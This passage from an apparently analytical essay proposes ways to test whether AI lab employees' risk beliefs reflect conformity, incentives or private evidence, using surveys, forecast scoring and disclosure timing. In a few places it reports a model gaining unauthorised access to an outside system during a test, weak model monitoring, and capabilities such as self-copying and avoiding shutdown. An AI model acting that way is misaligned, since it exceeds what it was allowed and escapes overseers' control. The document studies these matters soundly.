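| Both, if equal in size | 18% | 17.5% | −0.5 points |

Safety staff overstate their worry in front of colleagues, and capabilities staff understate it. The two distortions offset each other in a lab-wide average, which would make it seem that hardly anyone felt pressure, so the analysis has to treat each team separately.

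The researchers should collect all the answers before showing any, because answers shown early could influence people who haven't replied yet. They also have to display the answers they said they would display, or they will have deceived the staff. The test will understate the pressure if people in the private group suspect that a manager will find out what they said, which is a reasonable suspicion on a small team.

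This test measures pressure on the beliefs people report. It would not detect that conformity had changed the mind of Chloe, the invented contractor who eventually stopped believing in the danger, because she would say 3% under either condition. The researchers could ask everyone again in private six months later. If people who gave visible answers have moved towards their team's view, saying something in public may have led them to believe it, much as arguing a side did for the debaters.

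### Asking people to guess what colleagues think

People can only conform to what they think their colleagues believe, and they may be wrong. A survey can ask staff for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at their colleagues' average estimate. If the true average were 18% and the average guess were 9% (invented figures), many employees might be keeping quiet about a worry that most of their colleagues share, which is known as pluralistic ignorance.

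Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this pattern among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended in sessions of 30 people from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

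The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who weren't told the figure, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 points higher among those who were. The increase came from men who had underestimated the support around them. Three to five months later, wives of men who were told the figure were also 10 points more likely to have applied for a job outside the home, from a base of 6%.

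Some men might have said they agreed only because it sounded modern. To check, the researchers used a list experiment, which hides each person's answer, in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Estimated agreement was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly, so the support seems to have been sincere.

The correction changed what the men did, but Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again. Most of the men had supported women working from the start, and may just have become more willing to act on that view. A similar correction at a lab could make worried employees speak up without making anyone more worried. An observer who heard only the public discussion would then think opinions had changed.

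Errors of this kind may be specific to one question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects their families. Lab employees might likewise misjudge their colleagues' views on extinction but judge their views on job losses fairly accurately.

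In another national survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives made only small errors, while men who rarely discussed it made very large ones. If the same pattern holds at the labs, and Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff debate the dangers more openly than OpenAI's, OpenAI employees should be worse at guessing what their colleagues think.

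Correcting employees' beliefs about their colleagues' views is harder to interpret for AI risk than for women's work, because colleagues' estimates of risk are also evidence. An engineer who learns that hundreds of well-informed people are more worried than she had assumed has a good reason to worry more. It would help to collect both private answers and answers that colleagues can see. If the correction changed only the visible answers, staff had been hiding what they thought. If it changed the private answers too, some people had changed their minds, either because they wanted to agree with their colleagues or because they had learned something.

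### Changing desks

Moving someone to a new desk changes the people they talk to, often without changing their job or pay. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) used such moves to study Google's internal betting markets. Staff bet on questions such as how many users Gmail would have and whether a project would finish on time. They used an artificial currency that Google converted into raffle tickets, for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Between 2005 and 2007, 1,463 employees made at least one trade.

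The researchers had the exact locations of people's desks. An employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the buying side of a trade in an outcome if a colleague who sat 10 feet away had bet on it. The similarity faded with distance, and employees on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than employees in different cities. Professional relationships strongly predicted similar trades, but friendship did not.

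Neighbours might have traded alike without influencing each other if Google had seated like-minded people together. But Google moved its US employees about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could compare each trader with current neighbours, neighbours from three months earlier and people who would become neighbours three months later. If like-mindedness explained the pattern, future neighbours should already have traded alike, but they hardly did, while current and past neighbours did. Google (2008) reported on its blog that the correlation starts soon after people are seated near one another.

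This is good evidence that neighbours influenced one another but weak evidence that they conformed. Cowgill and colleagues interpret the result as information sharing, which seems right. Someone who hears from a neighbour that a project is running late has a good reason to bet that it will miss its deadline. The prizes also rewarded accuracy rather than agreement.

People's beliefs can also shift in the same direction without them talking to each other. The optimism of Google's traders averaged about 10 percentage points, and it was 4.4 points higher after a day when the company's share price had done 2% better. Two employees who had never met could have become more optimistic on the same morning because they had both seen the share price. At a lab, an impressive demonstration or an alarming test result could similarly shift the beliefs of everyone in a room in the same direction.

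Researchers could separate conformity from information sharing by asking colleagues who sit near each other to forecast events that will soon be settled. Suppose two engineers' forecasts are 20 points apart before they sit together and 8 points apart afterwards (invented figures). If both have also become more accurate, they have probably been exchanging information. If they agree more but are no more accurate, conformity is more likely, though they may have shared misleading information. Researchers could also check who changes their opinion. When a junior engineer who ran the relevant tests joins a row of senior people who have not seen the results, information sharing should move the seniors' opinions towards the junior engineer's, while conformity should move the junior engineer's opinion towards theirs.

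Researchers can't score forecasts about extinction, but they can still measure how far a person's risk belief moves towards the beliefs of new neighbours. They should use the answers that the neighbours gave before the move, because afterwards the newcomer may have influenced them. In an invented example, an engineer's old neighbours average 10% and the new ones average 20%. Her own estimate then rises by 3 points, while the estimates of similar colleagues who did not move rise by 1:

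Pull of new neighbours = (3 − 1) / (20 − 10) = 0.2

She has moved a fifth of the way from one group's view to the other's. One person's answers are too noisy to show this. Under the assumptions of the applicant panel, detecting an average change of 2 points would take about 940 people who moved and as many who did not. A large lab that moved people as often as Google did would reach that number quickly. But labs, like most companies, probably seat people by project, so people who get new neighbours often also get new work and see new evidence. The cleanest cases would be people who keep their project and move only because the office has run out of space.

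### What a list of signatures can show

Researchers can get data on lab employees from a public statement, without running a survey. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by lab employees, lists many signatories' names, employers and job titles. A researcher could use public career profiles and publications to work out when these people joined their labs, which teams they were on and what they had written about AI risk beforehand. The researcher could then compare the share of a lab's safety staff who signed with the share of its capabilities staff who did, without needing anyone's permission.

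Those percentages would be difficult to calculate because the researcher also needs to know how many people on each team did not sign. Job titles often don't identify the team. "Member of Technical Staff", a title that several OpenAI and Anthropic signatories use, could describe someone in safety or in capabilities. A copy of the list from the day of publication has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatories. Even the named signatories can be hard to match with other records. One OpenAI employee appears only as "roon", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

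Copies of the list of signatories from different days would show the order in which people signed. The list had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). If team members signed just after their manager, the manager's example might have persuaded them, or the manager might only have forwarded the link.

The labs' own positions make some signatures more informative than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed this kind of approach the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was itself more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist signed anyway. Signing took more conviction for an engineer at Meta, who was publicly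 disagreeing with the chief executive, than for one at Anthropic, who was agreeing. The organisers checked signatories' identities, so they could presumably count the anonymous ones by employer. A larger anonymous share at Meta than at Anthropic would suggest that Meta's staff felt less free to sign openly.

A signature still does not measure what the signatory believes. Stan notes that the statement does not even ask anyone to slow down now, and the personal comments show how much signatories' reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI and Christian Ryan of Anthropic each count as one signature, though Gao described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and Ryan wrote about the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of all.

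The executives' names add to the problem. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta are among the first 20 names on the page. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his view known in a podcast interview on the day the statement appeared, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). An unworried engineer might sign to please such leaders or because it seemed odd not to, while a worried one might not bother because more powerful people had already made the point. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. People who sign for that reason are sending a message to others, which they could do without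 holding any particular estimate of the risk.

Pressure to sign can also grow with the number of signatures. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Because almost everyone signed, an outsider could not tell committed supporters from people who were afraid to stand out.

An experiment could measure how much leaders' names affect employees' willingness to sign a statement on AI risk and their own estimates of that risk. Researchers would show lab employees a new statement, with executives' names underneath for a random half and without them for the rest. Each employee would say in private whether they would sign and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose 40% would sign without the names and 60% with them, while the average risk estimate is 12% in both groups (invented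 figures). The names would then have increased the share willing to sign by half without changing the average risk estimate.

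## Testing whether insiders know something outsiders do not

A new engineer at a frontier lab gets a salary, shares, colleagues and access to unpublished results in the same week. To study the effect of shares, researchers can compare employees who see the same evidence but hold different numbers of them. To study the effect of colleagues, they can use desk moves, which change who someone sits near without changing their pay. Private evidence is the hardest of the four explanations to isolate, because labs show it almost exclusively to people who already have the job.

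Private evidence is information about the world, so unlike money or social pressure, it should make people's forecasts more accurate and change the minds of outsiders who see it. Researchers can look for these effects by scoring forecasts, recording who changes their mind first around a disclosure, and showing outsiders the evidence. They can also check whether employees' beliefs change the way learning would change them, which doesn't require seeing the evidence.

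### Scoring forecasts that have come due

To compare accuracy, a researcher asks staff and outsiders for the probability of events whose outcomes will be known in a year or two, then scores each answer by its squared error. Suppose staff give a model an 80% chance of passing a certain test and outsiders give it 50% (invented figures). If the model passes, the staff's error is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the outsiders' is 0.25. Over enough varied questions, though, enthusiasm alone would not give staff the better score. If they said 80% every time and only half the events happened, their average error would be 0.34, while outsiders who said 50% every time would average 0.25.

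Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress. Their forecasts would have been about right if they had allowed six to 18 months for what they expected within six.

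| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
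| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

We would expect this ranking if people closer to the labs knew more. But it is weak evidence that they have private information, partly because "AI experts" include many academics and the company leaders are a handful of people who chose to make predictions in public. The forecasts also cover a single period in which progress was faster than almost anyone expected, so a person who knew nothing and always answered "sooner" would have ranked near the top. The best check is a question where "sooner" was the wrong answer, such as whether AI would have had large effects on GDP and employment by now. Todd and most forecasters correctly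 said no.

Another reason for caution is that lab staff may have forecast well because the labs recruit people who read public trends correctly, which would be selection. Outsiders could also do well without any secrets. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, although the data on both were public. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already left OpenAI when it appeared. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as that scenario described.

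Experts have less of an advantage in other scorings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. On the 38 questions with outcomes by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the subjects included bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the overall result could hide an expert advantage on AI. Outsiders can also do well over a single year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median forecast in one survey was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage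 points too low.

A better design would ask staff some questions on which they have private information and some on which they don't. Anthropic's employees see unpublished results from Anthropic but not from OpenAI. If they forecast better only because they understand AI well, they should beat outsiders by about the same margin on questions about either company. The average squared errors below are invented.

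| Questions about | Anthropic staff | Outside engineers | Staff advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next models | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI's next models | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The difference between the two advantages, 0.06, estimates what private evidence adds. OpenAI's staff should show the reverse pattern. The questions should be about test results rather than release dates, because employees help decide when their own company releases a model.

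The Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts allows a similar comparison of one person's forecasts before and after joining a lab. If an expert's forecasts improved more after joining than those of experts who stayed outside, selection could not easily explain the difference.

### Who moves first around a disclosure

If staff hold private evidence that later becomes public, their beliefs should change before the disclosure, and outsiders' beliefs should move toward theirs afterward. A disclosure on 5 November 2026 would have suited this test. In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as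 plausible.

Outsiders learned more on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

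Suppose that researchers had asked Anthropic staff and outside experts to estimate this speed-up on three dates (invented figures).

| Group | July 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Outside experts | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Share of the gap that outsiders closed = (1.8 − 1.4) / (1.9 − 1.4) = 80%

Staff moved first and outsiders followed, as we would expect if staff had private evidence. If staff had raised their estimates only because their colleagues had, there would be no particular reason to expect an independent assessment to bring outsiders to the same figure. Researchers would also need to rule out other news from that November. They could ask outsiders about the speed-up at Google DeepMind, on which METR's assessment had little bearing. If those estimates rose just as much, the assessment probably didn't cause the rise.

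OpenAI's employees would make a useful third group. They have shares in a frontier lab and colleagues who work on AI all day, but they can't see Anthropic's data. If they answered 1.4 in October, like the outside experts, the ordinary pressures of lab work would not explain why Anthropic's staff said 1.9. If they already answered 1.9, the reason might be something all lab employees share, or they might have seen a similar speed-up in their own company's data.

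The actual disclosure came in stages, which would blur the result. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Some outsiders had also reached the assessment's central finding on their own. Four days after the assessment, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had moved many people towards expecting advanced AI sooner, but he described its central finding as "what has been obviously happening". Someone who already believed the finding would change their views little after its disclosure. The baseline survey should therefore come before the first hint, in this case before August.

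Insiders can also be late to learn about their own company. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, because an error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and the company disclosed it on 9 September. A researcher who assumed employees had known since January would look for a change of belief in the spring, before employees had any news to react to. The researcher needs the date when ordinary employees could have heard the news, which may be only days before the public did.

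Disclosing incidents can also reassure outsiders if they expected more of them. An outsider who had imagined a dozen might be relieved to read about four. Researchers should ask people what they expect a company to disclose before they read the disclosure, as well as what they conclude from it afterwards.

### Showing outsiders the evidence

The most direct test is to give outsiders the inside information without employing them. METR's reviewers came close to this for the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), when Anthropic let them read the internal version of its August report. That version contained examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

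Nobody in that group had joined Anthropic, so neither owning its shares nor working there can explain their change of view. The change is good evidence that at least some of what insiders know would matter to an outsider. The private material here was less reassuring than the public material, although people often assume that insiders are calmer because they have seen reassuring results.

Outsiders with access to non-public material do not always agree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used such material to assess an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. After reading the private August report, METR agreed that such risks had been low in July. However,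 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Disagreement lasts partly because inside evidence can be ambiguous. METR says that much of the material Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Some published figures are also open to interpretation. On Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Someone with a motive to expect fast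 progress could sincerely choose the reading that supports it, so ambiguous private evidence can increase the effect of incentives on beliefs.

METR's staff are also unusual outsiders. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and share a research centre with some of them. Conformity could partly explain why such reviewers came to agree with lab employees, but their disagreements are harder to explain that way. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the publication process.

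A stronger access test would use a lottery. Researchers would recruit experts with no ties to a lab, ask for their risk estimates, and then give a random half the internal version of a report and the other half the public version. Everyone would answer again afterwards. Suppose that the lab's staff average 6%, experts who read the public version end at 12%, and experts who read the internal version end at 9% (invented figures):

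Share of the gap due to the document = (12 − 9) / (12 − 6) = 50%

Detecting this 3-point effect would take about 130 experts per group, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, as before, and a correlation of 0.9 between experts' answers before and after reading. The other half of the gap could come from money, colleagues or selection, or from evidence that a document can't convey, such as the first-hand experience of progress that lab researchers describe.

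The lab should not choose what the outside experts read, because it could pick its most reassuring results. Researchers could instead ask employees which unpublished finding most changed their minds and show the experts those findings. If the experts' views did not change, that would count more strongly against the idea that private evidence explains employees' beliefs than the same result with any other document.

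### Checking that beliefs move the way learning does

Sometimes a lab won't show its evidence to anyone. Researchers can still check whether employees' beliefs change too much or too little for people who are learning, using a result from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. It needs two measures of a person's belief *p* in an event that will either happen or not:

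Movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

Uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the person's estimate is 50%, and is zero when they are sure either way. For a rational learner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the learner eventually finds out the answer, their uncertainty falls to zero, so their expected movement over the whole period is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their first estimate.

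In an invented example, an engineer puts the risk at 10% and is waiting for a test result. A good result would lower her estimate to 4% and a bad one would raise it to 16%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Either way her belief moves by 6 points, so movement is 0.06², or 0.0036. Her uncertainty is now 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. After the test it will be either 0.0384 or 0.1344, which average 0.0864. The expected fall in uncertainty is 0.0036, the same as the movement.

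The two match because a rational learner can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. The engineer's possible estimates, 4% and 16%, average 10%, which is what she already believes. If she expected the test to leave her at 6% on average, she should lower her estimate today.

Suppose a colleague raises his estimate from 10% to 20% after an impressive demonstration, lowers it to 10% after a reassuring test, and then repeats both changes. His movement is 4 × 0.1², or 0.04, but he is as uncertain as when he started. One such year proves little, since genuine evidence can point in opposite directions. If the beliefs of staff as a group kept moving more than their uncertainty fell, they would probably be treating each piece of news as more informative than it is, or forgetting what they knew before. Too little movement would suggest that they cling to their first view or ignore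 news. Either result would weaken the claim that evidence alone explains their beliefs.

Some excess movement in beliefs is normal. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who followed nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In large betting markets on sport, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal. A researcher should therefore compare lab staff with other forecasters as well as with the rational ideal.

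Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Lab employees often see minor test results, while outsiders occasionally get a major disclosure. Employees might therefore revise their beliefs too much and outsiders too little, even if neither group had a motive to believe one thing or another. Underreaction would also make outsiders slow to catch up after a disclosure.

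The test can also detect a steady drift. If every recruit in an intake falls from 10% to 3% within a year, movement is only 0.0049, while uncertainty falls by 0.0609, about 12 times as much. In a single intake, this may be because everyone saw the same encouraging result, as Dev did. It would be more suspicious if the same fall happened in intake after intake while similar outsiders did not change. Incentives or conformity could produce such a regular fall, but so could evidence, if each new group arrived with too pessimistic a view of the lab's safeguards.

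This test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the total movement in the sample is at least 3. If beliefs typically change by 5 points between surveys, each change adds 0.0025 (0.05 squared) to the total, so the study needs 1,200 changes. A hundred employees who answered every month for a year would supply them. Random errors in people's answers also look like movement. Errors of 2 points add 0.0008 to each squared change on average, about a third of what a real 5-point change adds. Asking everyone the question twice, as in the baseline survey, would let researchers subtract these errors.

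### Eight weeks of argument between worried and unworried experts

The access test assumes that people who see the same evidence will reach similar beliefs. An experiment from 2023 gives reason to doubt this. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute reports on 22 people who spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 worried participants were all domain experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

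The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

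Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Differing expectations about the near future were not the main cause either. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair.

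The groups disagreed more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group giving a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30% to outcomes as severe as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

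These estimates predate today's models, so they are poor evidence of what either group would say now. The lack of agreement still matters for lab studies, because differences this deep would exist before anyone took a job and would persist through eight weeks of shared reading. If outsiders with full access to a lab's evidence still disagreed widely with its staff, the cause might be different starting assumptions rather than bias the lab created.

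For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is reasonable to treat the judgement of well-informed peers as evidence, but in a survey this would look much like conformity.

### Accuracy about capabilities and accuracy about catastrophe

The main objection to scoring forecasts is that someone can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will cause a catastrophe. In the 2023 experiment, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important cognitive work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Yet their final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. Scoring capability forecasts like these would hardly distinguish between the groups.

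Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 1% (invented figures), and an observer trusts them equally. If the decade passes safely, the observer's confidence in the second expert should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because that expert gave survival a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%. If the decade ends in extinction, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far a good record on questions due by 2030 should increase trust in someone's estimate for 2100.

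The objection holds for overall risk estimates but is weaker for the separate steps towards a catastrophe, because some questions about alignment and safeguards do produce a record. For example, after finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about. Before the search, researchers could have asked safety staff, capabilities staff and outsiders how many such cases it would find. An accurate answer would show some understanding of how often models misbehave and how well a company notices, which bears more directly on the dispute about catastrophe than a score in mathematics does.

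The results of such questions might also persuade people who are not persuaded by arguments. In the 2023 experiment, sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unconvincing, but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their estimates. If insiders repeatedly predicted those demonstrations better than outsiders did, their views on alignment and safeguards would deserve more weight. This would not be a reason to give more weight to their views on whether society could recover from a disaster, because lab staff get no practice at judging that from internal data.

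## Obstacles to collecting the data, and ways round them

Most of these designs need data that the labs or their employees must agree to provide. The labs hold the applicant lists, start dates and share records, and employees decide whether to answer a survey and how frankly.

### Who runs the survey

A lab can learn a great deal by studying its own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews and examined internal records of how staff used its coding tool. A year later, Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's sales staff were closing more deals per person, and that hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. Similar records might show whether candidates' attitudes to AI risk affected who got an offer. But Anthropic decides which questions to study and which results to publish.

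An outside team has no staff list to work from. Field and colleagues found their interviewees by searching the literature, approaching people from conference workshops and asking for introductions. These methods favour people who publish or have the right contacts.

Employees also have different reasons to shade their answers depending on who is asking.

| | Survey run by the employer | Survey run by outsiders |
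|---|---|---|
| What staff may fear | A manager could trace a worried answer | A leak, or breaking a confidentiality agreement |
| What staff may wish to signal | Loyalty, or a desire for the company to slow down | A warning to the public, or a defence of the company against its critics |
| Who may be keener to reply | People who trust the company | People with a grievance or a strong interest in AI risk |

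If employees expect the company to publish the results, those with shares also have a reason to sound confident about its technology.

A lab and a university could measure these effects together by sending the same questions in the same week, with the employer's name on a random half of the invitations and the university's on the rest. Suppose 30% of those who reply to the employer put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, compared with 42% of those who reply to the university. The 12-point difference could mean that people were less frank with one of the two, or that different people replied. Comparing the teams and length of service of the two groups would help show which, but people on the same team can still differ in how much they trust their employer.

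To stop a lab from suppressing an unwelcome result, the university could insist on a contract, signed before the first survey, that lets the lab delay publication by a month to remove trade secrets but not prevent it. Labs that expect embarrassing results are the least likely to sign, so the labs that do sign may not be typical.

### People who do not reply

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 expressed worry about automated AI research. The share of all 182 who have this worry could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 who did not take part share it, to 97%, if all of them do.

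This calculation gives worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest figures that are consistent with the answers. In an invented example, 40% of a lab's staff reply to a survey and 91% of them say yes:

Lowest possible share = 0.40 × 91% ≈ 36%

Highest possible share = 36% + 60% = 96%

The distance between the bounds equals the share of people who did not reply, so a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

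Anthropic's August 2026 poll had 1,334 respondents, 91% of whom expected a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030. Compton puts the company's staff at roughly 5,300 in November. If the company invited everyone, about a quarter replied, and the share of all staff who expected such a discovery could be anywhere from about 23% to 98%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The lower bound is below the public's 39%, so the answers alone don't prove that staff expect faster progress than the public. But for the two groups to be equal, only about 22% of the employees who didn't reply could have expected such a discovery, which is hard to believe when 91% of those who replied did.

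Researchers can also calculate how different the non-responders would have to be to cancel out a change over time. If the average risk estimate of the 40% who reply falls by 5 points, the average among the other 60% would have to rise by at least 3.3 points for the staff average not to fall. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

The best way to narrow the bounds is to follow up with a random sample of the people who did not reply. Suppose the lab in the invented example has 1,000 employees, so 600 did not reply. The researchers pick 100 of them at random, telephone them and offer to pay for their time. Eighty answer, and 48 of those say yes. The share among all 600 is then probably between 48% and 68%, so the share for the whole lab is probably between 65% and 77%. Because 100 people stand in for 600, chance could move each bound for the whole lab by about 5 points.

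That is much better than 36% to 96%, but it requires researchers to know who hasn't replied, which may worry people who were promised anonymity. Employees might also take repeated requests from their employer as orders. Those who still refuse may be the people with the most reason to hide their views.

Collecting more answers from volunteers does not solve the problem. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 23,075 people from 146 countries completed a short version of Anthropic's questions on the company's website in 48 hours. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because there was no list of people to invite.

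### How three facts identify one person

Removing names protects very few people on a small team. In an invented example, a lab publishes survey answers together with each person's team, hiring year and share status:

| What a reader knows | Employees who match |
|---|---|
| Works on a particular safety team | 30 |
| And joined in 2024 | 5 |
| And has sold shares | 1 |

A colleague who knows who sold shares can use that to find a seller's risk estimate in the data, even in a large survey. Forty teams, five hiring years and three kinds of share status (none vested, some vested, some sold) make 600 combinations. If Anthropic's 1,334 respondents were spread across these at random, about one in nine would be the only person in their combination.

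**Coarser categories can make participants harder to identify.** Three kinds of team, two hiring periods and two kinds of share status make only 12 combinations, with an average of 111 people in each. Field and colleagues labelled all seven current lab employees "Research Scientist" at a "Frontier AI Company", so a reader can't tell whether a remark came from OpenAI or Meta. But five of the other participants, including the only startup founder, each had a unique label.

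Broad categories also remove detail that some designs need. If the data give only the year each person joined, researchers can't compare people who joined a few weeks apart. Publishing averages only for groups of ten or more doesn't always protect anonymity either. Suppose a team of ten averages 20%, then one person leaves and the other nine, whose answers haven't changed, average 18%. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the person who left answered 38%.

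**A trusted third party.** The detail can stay in the analysis if nobody who sees the answers knows whose they are:

1. The lab gives each employee a code number and sends the codes, start dates and share records to an independent data centre, without names.
2. Employees send their answers and codes to the data centre, which matches the two files.
3. The university analyses the matched file on the centre's computers and takes away only averages and similar results.

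The lab holds the key that links names to codes but never sees the answers. If employees distrust that arrangement, another organisation could issue the codes and hold the key instead. Someone has to keep the key until the last round of a panel survey, perhaps for several years, and a hacker or a court could obtain it during that time.

**Added noise.** Researchers can also add a random amount to each average before publishing it. In one common version, known as differential privacy, the noise is large enough that changing one person's answer can't make any published figure much more likely. For an average of answers between 0% and 100%:

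Typical noise = 100 points / (number of people × ε)
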